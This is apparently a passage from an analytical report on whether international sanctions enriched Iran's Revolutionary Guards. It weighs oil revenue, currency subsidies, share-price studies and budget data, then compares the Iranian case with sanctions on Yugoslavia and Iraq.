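The draft budget for the following year, which began in March 2025, raised the allotment to 583,000 barrels a day. The government valued this oil at €57.50 a barrel, or slightly over €12 billion for the year, up from €4.3 billion. The allotment was less than a third of the 1.85 million barrels a day that the government hoped to export. The Jerusalem Post reported it as 51 per cent of oil revenue, but that percentage must refer to a smaller total, probably what remained after the national oil company and a state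 savings fund had taken their shares. It therefore does not confirm Reuters' estimate.

The same budget line covers the regular army and the police as well as the Guards. *Tax Increase in Iran to Finance the IRGC and Religious Institutions*, published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, nevertheless reports that the Guards alone receive half of oil export revenue, more than $13 billion. This appears to be the same €12 billion converted into dollars, but the description omits the army and police.

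Two rules, described by Iran International in April 2025, protected the armed forces' oil income. The military had priority in selling oil, so a fall in exports would first reduce the civilian government's share. If the military could not export its allotment, the government owed it the equivalent in cash. Tighter sanctions enforcement can therefore cut Iran's total oil income while raising the military's share of it. But the cash guarantee helps the military only as far as the government can pay.

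The draft budget for the year from March 2026 continued this trend, leaving the civilian government about $2 billion of oil revenue. Iran International put the Guards' share at several times that. Jalilvand argues that the Guards had once depended on money from the state, but sanctions had by then made the state depend on hard currency that the Guards collected.

### The cost of evasion and who received it

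Iran Open Data, a non-profit data-journalism project, estimated that Iran earned about $23.2 billion from oil exports in the year to March 2025. Tanker movements and benchmark prices suggested that it could have earned more than $28 billion. Kamiar and Hajdari, who report the estimate, attribute the gap of roughly $5 billion to the costs of evading sanctions, such as price discounts, intermediaries, shell firms, ship-to-ship transfers and storage at sea. They do not say how the money was divided among its recipients.

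A rough calculation suggests that the discount to refineries was the smaller part of the $5 billion gap. Brent crude, the usual benchmark, averaged roughly $75 to $80 a barrel that year. At that price, $28 billion is about a million barrels a day, and the gap is about $13 a barrel. According to Iran International's *Shadow fleet sustains Iran's oil flows but sanctions drive up costs*, Chinese buyers paid $2 a barrel less than Brent in May 2025 and $4 less in July. Those months fall just after the year of the estimate, but if the discounts were similar, refineries received less than a third of the gap. The rest would have gone to shippers, brokers and other middlemen, or reflects errors in the estimate.

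Some of those middlemen worked for the Guards, so their fees would be a loss to Iran's treasury but a gain to the Guards. Others were brokers in Iraq, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, who relabelled the oil as their own countries' product. DW's *How Iran ships oil around the world despite sanctions* (2025) concludes that most of the benefit from clandestine sales goes to a small Iranian elite and to China. That is plausible, but the report does not estimate how much each received, so we cannot use the $5 billion to measure the Guards' windfall.

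The Guards' entry into the trade may have added to the loss. The source involved in Chinese sales told Reuters that the Guards sold oil for $1–2 a barrel less than NICO, because buyers ran a greater risk in dealing with an organisation that Washington calls terrorist. Two Western sources put the average discount at $5. If the Guards sold 750,000 barrels a day, the extra discount would cost Iran about $270 million to $1.4 billion a year. The Guards could still have gained, since they controlled the proceeds from oil that NICO would otherwise have sold.

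Iran Open Data's estimate of $23.2 billion is also much lower than other figures for about the same period. OPEC put Iran's oil revenue for 2024 at over $46 billion, according to Otagh Iran Online's *Iran posts largest oil revenue gain among OPEC members in 2024* (2025). Iran's central bank reported almost $66 billion for the year to March 2025. Khatinoglu's *Iran bets on petroleum products for sanctions-busting profits* (2025) describes this total as covering both oil and petroleum products, while *Iran's oil exports at $67bn in year to March* (2025), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, attributes nearly the same sum to crude oil. The figures differ partly because they include different things and partly because prices are opaque. The US Energy Information Administration has to estimate Iran's revenue for that reason, according to its *SHIP Act* report. Iran Open Data's figure of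 a million barrels a day is also well below the exports that tanker trackers reported, so its estimate probably leaves some oil out.

### Cheap dollars

The government created another source of rents by selling foreign currency below its market price. After 2018 it offered dollars to importers of essential goods at 42,000 rials each. It scrapped that rate in 2022 and soon introduced another of 285,000 rials. In 2024 a dollar cost about 600,000 rials on the parallel market.

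Suppose a company gets permission to buy $1 million at the official rate to import animal feed. It pays 285 billion rials for dollars that would cost a competitor 600 billion at the market rate. If it sells the feed at the same price as its competitors, it gains 315 billion rials, or about $525,000 at the market rate. A dishonest importer can gain more by inflating the foreign invoice and reselling the spare dollars. But if officials make the importer sell the feed cheaply, the benefit passes to farmers and their customers.

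Importers profit from having permission to buy dollars at the low rate, so the profit goes to companies with influence over whoever grants that permission. Sanctions made dollars scarcer and widened the gap between the two exchange rates, but the Iranian government chose to fix a low rate and ration access to it. As its reserves ran down, the government repeatedly narrowed the list of eligible importers, which made a place on the list more valuable. Kamiar and Hajdari write that networks linked to the Guards had the best access, but they don't estimate how many dollars those networks received.

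The military's oil allotment worked in a similar way. Iran International reported in April 2025 that the budget valued this oil at about 600,000 rials to the euro, when a euro sold for 1.14 million on the open market. To settle a debt of 600 billion rials, the government would hand over oil worth €1 million. If the armed forces lost a fifth of that to discounts and shipping, they could still exchange the remaining €800,000 for 912 billion rials, while the treasury would have recorded a payment of 600 billion.

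President Masoud Pezeshkian announced on 1 January 2026 that the government would stop handing out subsidised dollars, saying they encouraged rent-seeking and failed to protect households (Iran International, *Iran president says government will stop subsidized dollar handouts*, 2026). The rial was already collapsing. Fortune (2026) put its loss of value since the war of June 2025 at 60 per cent, and merchants in Tehran had begun protesting in late December. The Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP, 2026) found that removing the preferential rates for essential goods made prices rise even faster. This suggests that some of the subsidy had been keeping food and other goods cheaper instead of going to insiders.

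The Guards also had power over private companies that did not need cheap dollars. Kohlmann describes how the Guards blocked the stock-market listing of Divar, Iran's leading classified-ads website, although they owned no shares in it. Measures of the Guards' assets or sales would not include this kind of power.

### A third, a half or more of GDP?

Journalists and officials often give a single percentage for the Revolutionary Guards' share of Iran's economy. These estimates differ mainly because they include different organisations.

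| Source | Share of the economy | Whose share |
|---|---|---|
| DW, 2020 | At least a third | The Guards, including religious foundations |
| Valadbaygi, 2025 | More than 50% in 2013 | The military and the bonyads together |
| Valadbaygi, quoted by Kohlmann, 2026 | About 50% by the late 2010s, and "well over half" now | The military and the bonyads together |
| Lacalle | 45–50% | The Guards alone |

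The lowest figure comes from DW's *Iran* (2020), which credits it to "most experts" without naming one. It says the Guards control this share through subsidiaries and religious foundations, so the figure seems to include at least some of the bonyads. Valadbaygi calculated the figure of more than 50 per cent himself, drawing on research for his 2024 book *Capitalism in Contemporary Iran*. His "military-bonyad complex" includes the regular army and the police as well as the Guards and the foundations.

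That figure is misleading when writers apply it to the Guards alone. The economist Lacalle, in *How the Iranian regime destroyed the economy*, attributes 45–50 per cent of economic activity to the Guards. If both his estimate and Valadbaygi's total of a little over half were right, the bonyads and their hundreds of companies would account for almost nothing.

Valadbaygi's figures do not establish a trend either. He puts the share at more than 50 per cent in 2013 and around 50 per cent in the late 2010s, which would mean it was flat or fell slightly during Rouhani's presidency, and he says it has grown since. But he also told Kohlmann that an exact share is difficult to estimate because the owners use holding companies, shell firms and charities. The difference between "around 50" and "well over half" may be no larger than the error in either estimate.

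Clingendael, the Dutch research institute that published Valadbaygi's calculation, published an article by Jalilvand eight months later, in June 2026. He writes that a percentage of GDP is "hard to provide due to data reliability issues". Khatam al-Anbiya's revenues escaped taxation and state oversight, so there are no ordinary tax records to consult. The Basij's foundation keeps setting up new companies, probably to evade sanctions, so a list of its holdings soon goes out of date.

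Even with honest accounts, a researcher would have to decide what to count. GDP measures the value that each firm adds, which is much less than its sales. Suppose Khatam al-Anbiya wins a $100 million contract and pays private subcontractors $80 million of it. It adds at most $20 million to GDP, but an estimate based on contract values would credit it with the full $100 million. A minority stake in a bank poses a similar problem, since the Guards may choose the bank's managers while other shareholders receive most of its profits. And if the Guards sell oil that the national oil company pumped, an estimate of their share will depend heavily on which of the two is credited with the oil.

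## Did sanctions cause the Guards' rise?

The Guards' businesses grew while sanctions on Iran tightened, and the popular account is that sanctions caused the growth. Testing this requires an estimate of how the Guards would have fared without sanctions. Economists have made such estimates for share prices, military budgets and household incomes, but none covers the Guards' whole income, much of which is secret.

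### Share prices during the nuclear talks

If a company profits from sanctions, investors should pay less for its shares when they learn that the sanctions may end. *On Target?* (Draca, Garred and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to the Tehran Stock Exchange. Its main study period runs from April 2012, when Iran resumed talks with the major powers over its nuclear program, to July 2015, when the talks produced a deal.

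Draca and colleagues started from 75 firms and other bodies that the United States, the European Union or the United Nations had identified as belonging to the Guards or to Setad, a conglomerate that the Supreme Leader controls. Only six of the 75 traded on the exchange, but members of the group held shares in another 44 companies that did. They compared these 50 connected firms with 88 that had no known link to either owner. They left out suppliers of the nuclear program, which might lose business under a deal, and firms whose links were distant or uncertain. The Guards' and Setad's holdings in the 50 firms were worth about $12.2 billion, a tenth of the exchange's total value.

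The best single test came in November 2013. Negotiators met in Geneva on a Wednesday evening, a few hours after the exchange had closed for its weekend. Encouraging reports came out on Thursday and Friday, and investors could act on them when trading resumed on Saturday. Early on Sunday, before the exchange opened, the negotiators announced an interim agreement. The economists estimated this equation:

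return of firm i on day t = α_i + φ × Geneva_t + θ × Connected_i × Geneva_t + u_it

α_i is the firm's usual daily return. Geneva_t equals 1 on the two trading days of the Geneva breakthrough and 0 on other days, and Connected_i equals 1 for a connected firm. φ is an unconnected firm's extra daily return on those two days, θ is the daily return a connected firm earned on top of φ, and u_it is everything else that moved the price.

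An unconnected firm beat its usual return by an estimated 0.65 percentage points a day (φ). A connected firm gained a further 1.26 points (θ), for a total of 1.9 points a day. Over the two days, this came to 1.3 points for an unconnected firm and 3.8 points for a connected one. The rise added about $465 million to the value of the Guards' and Setad's shares.

Ownership does seem to have mattered. Shares rose more in firms where the Guards and Setad held larger stakes. The gap between connected and unconnected firms was about the same when the economists compared only firms in the same industry. They also repeated the calculation for every other pair of trading days in the three years and never found as large a gap in favour of connected firms.

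But connected firms had lagged behind the others in the weeks before Geneva, so part of their gain might have been a rebound. To check, Draca and colleagues counted news articles about the talks on each day of the whole period. Connected firms responded more strongly to the news than unconnected ones, even excluding Geneva and the sixty trading days before it. On days when the talks clearly made progress, connected firms beat their usual return by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 points.

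Progress in the talks also made war less likely, which could have raised share prices regardless of sanctions. The economists tested this with 2012 prices from a betting market on whether the United States or Israel would bomb Iran. Tehran share prices fell when the odds of an airstrike rose, but shares in connected firms did not fall significantly more than others, so a lower risk of war probably does not explain the gap.

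Donald Trump's election in November 2016 provided a test in the opposite direction, because he had campaigned against the nuclear deal and few forecasters expected him to win.

| Event | Unconnected firms | Connected firms |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva agreement, two trading days | +1.3 points | +3.8 points |
| Trump's election, one trading day | −1.7 points | −3.0 points |

These results count against the idea that sanctions benefited the connected listed companies, either in absolute terms or relative to other listed companies. Investors expected the connected companies to earn more once sanctions ended, which means sanctions were reducing their profits. The connected companies also had more to recover than the others.

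Firms owned by the Guards and Setad may have been more sensitive to news of the talks partly because Western governments had singled out their owners. The Guards' firms were more sensitive throughout the period, but Setad's became so only after the US Treasury sanctioned Setad in June 2013. Draca and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the targeted measures worked.

### Income that share prices miss

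Listed shares are only part of what the Guards and Setad own. Reuters estimated that Setad's property alone was worth $52 billion in 2008, more than four times the two organisations' combined listed holdings. Share prices also don't reflect anything the Guards earn from smuggling through unlisted companies.

Even a modest smuggling business could outweigh the losses on shares. Using the reaction to Trump's election, Draca and colleagues estimate that complete relief from sanctions would have added about $1.8 billion to the value of the listed holdings. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, such as that American sanctions accounted for half of the total economic cost. If it is right, a smuggling operation that made $300 million a year would have matched the gain from relief in six years. The Guards as a whole could then have preferred sanctions to continue, although the managers of their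 listed companies wanted them to end.

Share prices also don't show how the owners acquired their shares. If a Guards investment fund bought a factory cheaply from an owner whom sanctions had ruined, the fund's shares would rise on good news from Geneva even though it had profited from sanctions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2006 that American pressure on Iranian banks had strengthened hardliners, and Draca and colleagues read the report as describing purchases of this kind.

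The study compared connected firms with unconnected firms large enough to trade on the exchange. A connected firm could lose more than those firms did and still lose less than a shopkeeper or a salaried teacher. Iran's GDP fell by 7.4 per cent in 2012 and inflation passed 25 per cent, but the study does not measure how much households lost as a result.

From Trump's election until the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, connected firms no longer responded more strongly than unconnected ones to news about sanctions. Investors may have stopped expecting sanctions to hit the Guards hardest. The measure of news may also have become worse, because the articles now covered Iranian missile tests and a confrontation at sea as well as diplomacy. The study ends as "maximum pressure" begins, so it provides no evidence about the years after 2020, when the Guards' reported role in the oil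 trade grew quickly.

### Official military spending

Military budgets provide a different test. In *Do Sanctions Constrain Military Spending of Iran?*, Dizaji and Farzanegan (2021) applied an autoregressive distributed lag model to annual figures for 1960 to 2017. The model relates each year's military spending to spending in earlier years and to current and past values of other influences, such as sanctions, national income and oil revenue.

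Past spending belongs in the model because budgets change slowly. Suppose each year's military budget equals 20 plus 80 per cent of the year before, so that it settles at 100. If sanctions reduce the 20 to 18, the budget falls to 98 in the first year and 96.4 in the second, and eventually settles at 90. The sanctions therefore cut the budget by 2 per cent in the short run and 10 per cent in the long run.

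Dizaji and Farzanegan graded the sanctions by intensity and found that each step up the scale lowered military spending by about 33 per cent in the long run. When they separated sanctions by who imposed them, they found that multilateral sanctions lowered spending by about 77 per cent in the long run and that sanctions imposed by the United States alone had no statistically significant effect.

The 77 per cent figure is more reliable as evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. It is the level at which spending would eventually settle if multilateral sanctions stayed in place and nothing else changed, and Iran's budget never fell that far in a single year. It also rests on one episode, 2006 to 2015, which the economists marked as the years of multilateral sanctions. Anything else that held down military spending in that period, and that their other variables didn't capture,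 would count as an effect of sanctions.

Farzanegan (2022), in *The Effects of International Sanctions on Iran's military spending*, reached a similar conclusion using the synthetic control method. The researcher builds an imaginary Iran from a weighted average of countries that did not face severe sanctions, choosing the weights so that the average resembles the real Iran as closely as possible before the sanctions. The researcher then tracks this average through the later years, keeping the weights fixed.

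In a made-up example, Iran spent $200 per person on its military before the sanctions, and two comparison countries spent $300 and $100. Weighting the two countries equally gives $200, which matches Iran. If they later spent $340 and $120, the same weights give $230 as the estimate of what Iran would have spent without the sanctions. If Iran actually spent $150, the estimated effect of the sanctions is a cut of $80 per person. Placebo tests repeat the calculation for countries or years without severe sanctions. If they often produce a gap of the same size, the result for Iran is probably weak evidence that sanctions had an effect.

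Farzanegan estimated that the 2012 sanctions lowered Iran's military spending by about $117 per person a year in 2013–15, or roughly $9 billion a year for a country of almost 80 million people. The estimate passed placebo tests.

Both studies therefore find that the income effect outweighed the security effect in the official accounts. But the government began paying the Guards in oil at about the same time. Suppose it cut their cash budget by $3 billion and gave them oil that they sold for $2 billion. If the published military budget left out the oil, it would show a loss of $3 billion when the Guards had lost only $1 billion. If they had sold the oil for $4 billion, they would have gained $1 billion even though their official budget shrank.

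Setad adds to the problem because its revenues gave the Supreme Leader money that neither parliament nor the ordinary budget process controlled, according to the Reuters investigation that Draca and colleagues cite. National military spending totals also combine the Guards with the regular army, so they cannot show whether the Guards protected their own budget at the army's expense.

The budget studies rule out the version of the popular account in which foreign pressure led Tehran to spend more public money on its armed forces. They do not show how much the Guards earned from other sources.

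### A smaller middle class

The Guards might gain relative to the rest of the country if sanctions ruined their competitors. In *The Effect of International Sanctions on the Size of the Middle Class*, Farzanegan and Habibi (2025) looked at Iranians living on $11 to $110 a day, in 2011 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. That group grew from about 30 per cent of the population in 1996 to 65 per cent in 2010, then began to shrink after the sanctions of 2012.

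Philipps-Universität Marburg's *International Sanctions and the Shrinking of Iran's Middle Class* (2025) also uses the synthetic control method, which compares Iran with a weighted mix of other countries. In the working paper, released earlier that year, the mix was 31 per cent Qatar, 24 per cent Tunisia, 20 per cent Nigeria, 19 per cent Azerbaijan and 6 per cent Malaysia. Its middle class closely matched the size of Iran's until 2012, then kept growing. The working paper estimated that Iran's middle class was smaller than the mix's by an average of 11 percentage points of the population in 2012–19. The published version puts the gap at 17 points, or 12 by a related method.

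The range from 11 to 17 shows how much the estimate depends on the details of the model. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, had already objected to using the method for Iran, arguing that the country has had no clear period without sanctions before 2012 to match against and that nobody knows which countries belong in the comparison. Still, every version of the estimate shows a large loss. In surveys, the share of Iranians who placed their household in the middle of the income scale also fell, from 79 per cent in 2005 to 64 per cent in 2020.

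A smaller middle class does not by itself show that anyone gained, even relative to others. Because the lower limit is fixed at $11, if every Iranian, including every Guards commander, lost a fifth of their income, many households would fall below the limit and the middle class would shrink, even though everyone's share of total income stayed the same. To find a relative gain, we need to know how total income was divided.

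Farzanegan and Habibi report that Iran's Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all the income), rose from about 34 in the early 2010s to 37.4 in 2018. They also write that firms linked to the Guards gained by expanding trade through indirect channels, and that state enterprises and well-connected businessmen bought bankrupt companies. They do not test either of these claims in their statistical model.

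### Rich and poor households

Phenomenal World's *Coercion and Inequality* (2023) tracks how household spending was divided over two decades. Between 2007 and 2012, under the early UN sanctions, the share of the richest 5 per cent fell, partly because Ahmadinejad's government was handing out cash and building cheap housing. After 2012 it rose, and by 2020 it was 35 per cent, while the share of the bottom 80 per cent had fallen.

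That was about the same share as in the early 2000s, before the UN imposed any sanctions. The harsher sanctions may therefore have undone a temporary fall in inequality, but they did not raise it to a new high. These figures measure spending, and wealth could be distributed differently, since rich families save more of their income and tend to underreport what they spend.

Factory owners did well. In large industrial firms, wages fell from an average of 24 per cent of value added in the 2000s to 14 per cent in 2020. Among non-financial companies on the Tehran exchange, the average profit margin rose from 11 per cent in the four years before March 2018 to 26 per cent after Trump restored sanctions. Phenomenal World attributes the rise in margins to falling real wages and to the higher prices manufacturers could charge when imports became scarce.

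Inflation probably exaggerates the rise in margins. A company that buys steel for 80 and sells its goods for 100 has a margin of 20 per cent. If all prices rise by a quarter before the sale, it receives 125 and reports a margin of 36 per cent, but it must now pay 100 for the next batch of steel. Sanctions may also have raised profits per sale while lowering total profits.

The richest 5 per cent are about a million households, far more than the number of people who run the Guards' businesses. They include surgeons, exporters and factory owners with no special ties to the regime. The Guards and Setad own a good deal of Iranian industry, so they presumably shared in the higher margins, but the data do not separate them from other owners. We can conclude that owners gained relative to workers. This is consistent with a relative gain for the Guards but does not prove one.

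### Patronage before the harshest sanctions

The main rival explanation is that Iran's rulers made the Guards rich for domestic reasons and would have done so without sanctions. The order of events supports it. The Guards had entered construction by the early 1990s, and in 2004 the Supreme Leader approved the legal change that opened state companies to them. Laudati and Pesaran date the expansion of the Guards' commercial empire to Ahmadinejad's presidency of 2005–13, most of which came before the oil and banking sanctions of 2012.

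But UN sanctions began in the second year of the same presidency, so a friendly government and growing foreign pressure arrived almost together. To separate their effects, we would want years in which only one was present. Rouhani's presidency looks promising because he opposed the Guards' businesses, and sanctions eased and then tightened while he was in office. If sanctions alone drove the Guards' share of the economy, the share should have fallen after the nuclear deal and risen after 2018. If it depended on the president's favour instead, the share should have fallen throughout.

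The available estimates of that share are too rough to show either pattern. Rouhani's opposition is also a poor measure of patronage, because the Guards' most important patron was the Supreme Leader, who held office throughout. Laudati and Pesaran doubt that anyone can separate the economic distortions that sanctions caused from those that Iran's rulers would have created anyway.

The Guards' businesses depended on sanctions to different degrees. Their stakes in telecommunications and banking did not require sanctions, because a government that wanted to reward them could have transferred those shares in peacetime. Sanctions contributed to their gas contracts by driving out foreign companies, but the government chose the replacements. Selling oil through front companies depends almost entirely on sanctions, because the national oil company could otherwise sell openly at a better price.

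Even in the oil trade, the Guards received the windfall through patronage. The government could have relied on private traders or kept all sales with the national oil company, but it brought in the Guards. Sanctions may also have increased patronage. Farzanegan and Habibi write that the government had to give the Guards a more prominent role in ministries and public companies because they helped it evade sanctions. If so, some apparent domestic favouritism is an indirect effect of sanctions, but this rests on expert judgement, not measurement.

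On balance, patronage and privatisation seem to explain most of what the Guards owned by 2011, while sanctions explain more of what they did afterwards, especially in oil.

### Which of the three claims survives?

The claim that sanctions left the Guards better off in absolute terms has the weakest support. Sanctions reduced the official military budget and the value of the Guards' listed companies. Laudati and Pesaran estimate that without sanctions Iran could have grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year between 1989 and 2020, rather than the actual 3 per cent or so. Over 31 years, that difference would have made the economy between a third and four-fifths larger. If the Guards would have had 20 per cent of that larger economy, they would need 27 to 36 per cent of the actual one to be equally well off.

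The Guards' hidden income since 2018 may have been large enough to leave them better off in absolute terms, but nobody has shown that it was. Even if the organisation lost money overall, individual commanders and middlemen could still have made fortunes.

Sanctions more plausibly strengthened the Guards relative to some rivals than in absolute terms. Evidence from 2012–15 suggests that the Guards' listed companies lost ground to other listed companies. The case that the Guards gained power relative to the civilian government is much stronger, because sanctions created the need to smuggle oil and budget rules protected the military's share when exports fell. The Guards also probably lost less than salaried workers and small firms, although no study compares them directly.

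Whether sanctions increased the Guards' political power remains open. A government that depends on the Guards for foreign currency has a reason to listen to them, and smuggling gave them income that ministers could not easily cut. But none of these studies measures appointments or who won disputes in Tehran. For Iran, the evidence supports only the limited claim that, after about 2012, sanctions helped move the oil trade, and the foreign currency it earned, from civilian bodies to the Guards, whom earlier favours had already made rich.

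## Who ran the smuggling in other embargoed countries?

Iran's government gave much of its sanctioned oil trade to the Revolutionary Guards. Rulers of other embargoed countries handled sanctioned trade differently. In Serbia they shared it with gangsters, and in Iraq they kept it in civilian ministries. In Haiti, army officers ran both the country and its border.

### Yugoslavia, 1992–95

By 1992 only Serbia and Montenegro remained in Yugoslavia, and their leaders were backing Serb forces in the war in Bosnia. On 30 May the UN Security Council banned all trade with the two republics, as *The Ethics of International Sanctions* (2000) recounts. The embargo lasted until late 1995, when Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, accepted a peace agreement for Bosnia.

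*Criminalizing Consequences of Sanctions* (Andreas 2005) uses this case to develop a framework for the crime that sanctions can cause. It sorts the effects by where they occur, in the target country or its neighbours, and by when they occur, during the sanctions or after them.

| | During sanctions | After sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the target | Officials and criminals smuggle together, and ordinary people buy and sell on the black market | The partnerships continue, and corruption undermines the rule of law |
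| In neighbouring countries | Traders and border officials profit from supplying the target | Smuggling networks and corrupt officials remain |

The framework includes time, which the interest-group model of sanctions leaves out. However, it only classifies effects and does not predict their size or duration.

In Serbia, customs officials decided which goods could cross the border. The secret police had worked with paramilitary leaders during the wars and could protect them at home. Criminal gangs had lorries, foreign contacts and street sellers. Fuel and cigarettes suited all three groups because nearly everyone wanted them and they were easy to resell.

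The customs service also financed the security forces. Torkildsen (2002) traced this money in *Amended Expert Report of Morten Torkildsen*, written for the UN tribunal that tried Milošević. He concluded that from 1994 to 2000 the federal customs administration funded a scheme that bought equipment and supplies for the Yugoslav army and the Serbian interior ministry. He named Milošević and customs chief Mihalj Kertes among the participants.

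Sanctions cannot explain the whole scheme, because it continued for about five years after the trade embargo ended. Customs duties are also ordinary state revenue. If officials send $100 million of duties to the police instead of the treasury, the police gain, but the money is a windfall from sanctions only if the embargo increased what customs collected, for instance through payments from smugglers.

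The best-known private partner was Željko Ražnatović, a paramilitary leader called Arkan. During the embargo he owned many of the shops in a Belgrade arcade that sold imported fashion and American cigarettes, according to The Independent's *Serb smugglers make sport of West's embargo*. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) says he also smuggled and distributed oil, and rented out his tankers when he did not want to sell the fuel himself. His police contacts gave him access to dossiers and sometimes to confidential analyses, which helped him stay ahead of rivals. IWPR adds that coffee and foreign cigarettes earned him the most, but this seems to refer to the late 1990s, after the trade embargo.

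Private importers without such protection risked having their goods stopped by customs or stolen by a gang. Men like Arkan probably gained in absolute terms. It is easier to defend the claim that the security institutions as a whole gained relative to others, because Yugoslavia's economy shrank by about half in the early 1990s.

### The murder of Zoran Đinđić

Milošević fell in October 2000. Zoran Đinđić, an opposition leader who became Serbia's prime minister the next year, was shot dead outside his office in Belgrade on 12 March 2003. The gunman, Zvezdan Jovanović, was a deputy commander of state security's Special Operations Unit. Milorad Ulemek, a former commander of the unit, had organised the killing with the Zemun clan, a criminal gang from a Belgrade suburb. In 2007 a Belgrade court convicted twelve men over the assassination.

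The murder fits the part of Andreas's framework on the target country after sanctions. Secret policemen and gangsters were still working together more than seven years after the embargo, and they killed a prime minister whose government was preparing to arrest them.

But the partnership had other causes. State security created the forerunner of the Special Operations Unit in 1991 to fight in Croatia, a year before the trade embargo. The Zemun clan made its money from heroin and kidnapping, which would have been profitable without sanctions. Đinđić's side reached an understanding with Ulemek in October 2000, under which the unit did not defend Milošević, and the new government then left the unit in place. The unit's men also feared that Đinđić would send them to the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague.

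The embargo probably contributed to the conditions in which Đinđić was murdered, by making these men richer and giving the police and gangs several years of practice working together. But there is little basis for saying that he would have lived if the UN had never imposed it.

### What a full embargo adds to an arms embargo

Croatia is a partial test because it fought in the same wars but faced only an arms embargo. Andreas compared the two countries and found that the criminalizing effects in Croatia were substantial, but weaker and limited to a narrower part of society.

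The difference is partly one of scale. Suppose a country imports $200 million of weapons and $3 billion of civilian goods a year. If an arms embargo raises the price of weapons by half, and the government buys as many as before, it pays an extra $100 million. If a full embargo halves the volume of civilian imports and raises their price by 40 per cent, buyers pay an extra $600 million for the goods that still arrive. Households pay most of that, and much of the population has to buy petrol from smugglers.

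Customs officers also gain more power under a full trade embargo, because almost any import then depends on someone being willing to ignore the rules, even goods like coffee that an arms embargo would still allow.

Still, an arms embargo can leave a serious criminal legacy when it coincides with a war. The UN arms embargo also applied to Bosnia, whose government was short of weapons. Andreas's *The Clandestine Political Economy of War and Peace in Bosnia* describes how embargoes made the warring sides rely more on smuggling. According to the Wilson Center's *Criminalized Conflict*, smuggled arms helped Bosnian forces recover territory, which made the Serb leaders more willing to negotiate an end to the war. The same smuggling networks then helped to criminalise the state and economy after the war.

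The comparison with Croatia does not isolate the effect of comprehensive sanctions. Croatia had friendlier relations with the West, and it avoided Serbia's 1993 hyperinflation. Both differences would have left people there less dependent on the black market even if the UN had treated the two countries alike.

### Iraq's government-run trade

The Security Council imposed comprehensive sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait. From December 1996, the Oil-for-Food program let Iraq sell oil as long as buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Iraq could use the money only for approved purposes, mainly food, medicine and other civilian goods. It could still choose the companies that bought its oil and, except in the north, the companies that supplied the goods.

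The Independent Inquiry Committee, chaired by former US Federal Reserve head Paul Volcker, later investigated the program. In *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the committee estimated that Iraq sold almost $11 billion of oil and oil products outside the UN system between 1991 and March 2003.

| Buyer | 1991–96 ($bn) | 1997 to March 2003 ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
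| Jordan | 2.60 | 3.38 | 5.98 |
| Syria | – | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Turkey | – | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Egypt | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Private border trade | – | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Total | 2.60 | 8.39 | 10.99 |

Iraq conducted about nine-tenths of this trade under agreements with other governments. The oil ministry's marketing organisation kept the invoices. Iraq received more than $4.5 billion in cash and most of the rest in goods. Much of what investigators call smuggling was therefore the Iraqi government selling oil to neighbouring governments in breach of UN sanctions.

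Foreign governments knew about the smuggling. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that the United States tolerated the trade with Jordan and Turkey but not with Syria, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. UN inspectors worked at several border crossings but were authorized to inspect only the program's cargo.

Iraq also took money from the program itself. In August 2000, on Saddam's orders, his vice president told every ministry to collect a payment from suppliers. For example, if a supplier wanted $100 for a shipment, the ministry could write a contract for $110. The UN account paid $110, and the supplier returned $10 to Iraq. The government could spend these payments as it liked, even though the money had been reserved for civilian goods.

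The committee's final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), puts this illicit income at $1.8 billion, of which about $1.55 billion came from kickbacks on goods and $229 million from surcharges on oil. The surcharge figure is better documented, because for the largest kind of kickback the investigators had records of only about $198 million in payments and extrapolated the rest from other contracts. Smuggling earned roughly six times as much as the kickbacks and surcharges together.

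Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, looked for signs of bribes in Iraq's oil prices. Iraq could set its official price too low, which gave the buyer a profit, and then ask for part of that profit back. They measured the gap between the prices of Iraqi oil and similar oils before and during the program. If, for example, Iraqi oil sold for $1 a barrel less than similar oils before the program and $1.50 less during it, they would treat the extra 50 cents as deliberate underpricing.

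Their central estimate was that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes this way, or 2 per cent of its oil revenue. That is more than five times the surcharges the committee counted. The method could detect unrecorded payments, but the estimate depends on how much of the buyers' profit Iraq is assumed to have recovered. In a 2005 working paper, Hsieh and Moretti put the total rents from underpricing at $5 billion and the bribes at between $0.7 billion and $2 billion. By those figures, at least $3 billion would have stayed with buyers and middlemen outside the Iraqi government.

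Some of them were political allies. Heaton (2005) examined how Iraq rewarded its supporters with contracts for underpriced oil. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil sold under the UN Oil-for-Food program, while Iraq blacklisted all but one American oil company after May 1998.

Iraq's government was willing to give up a lot of revenue to control some of the money itself. In late 2000 its demand for surcharges drove away buyers and stopped exports for twelve days. The dispute cost the UN program an estimated €2 billion in revenue by March 2001, although the unsold oil remained in the ground. Iraq also accepted low prices from its neighbours. It invoiced about $5.3 billion for crude oil that it sold outside the program from January 2000. The same barrels would have brought $7.1 billion at UN-approved prices, but that money would have gone into the UN account.

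The Iraqi regime almost certainly lost income in absolute terms under sanctions, which casts doubt on Mertens's claim that they increased Saddam's own budget. Iraq had earned roughly $15 billion a year from oil before it invaded Kuwait. Its illicit oil sales averaged about $430 million a year from 1991 to 1996, half of it in cash, and reached only $2.5 billion in 2002, the best year. The claim could still be right if Saddam had personally controlled very little of the earlier revenue, but that is hard to believe of a dictator with his power over the state.

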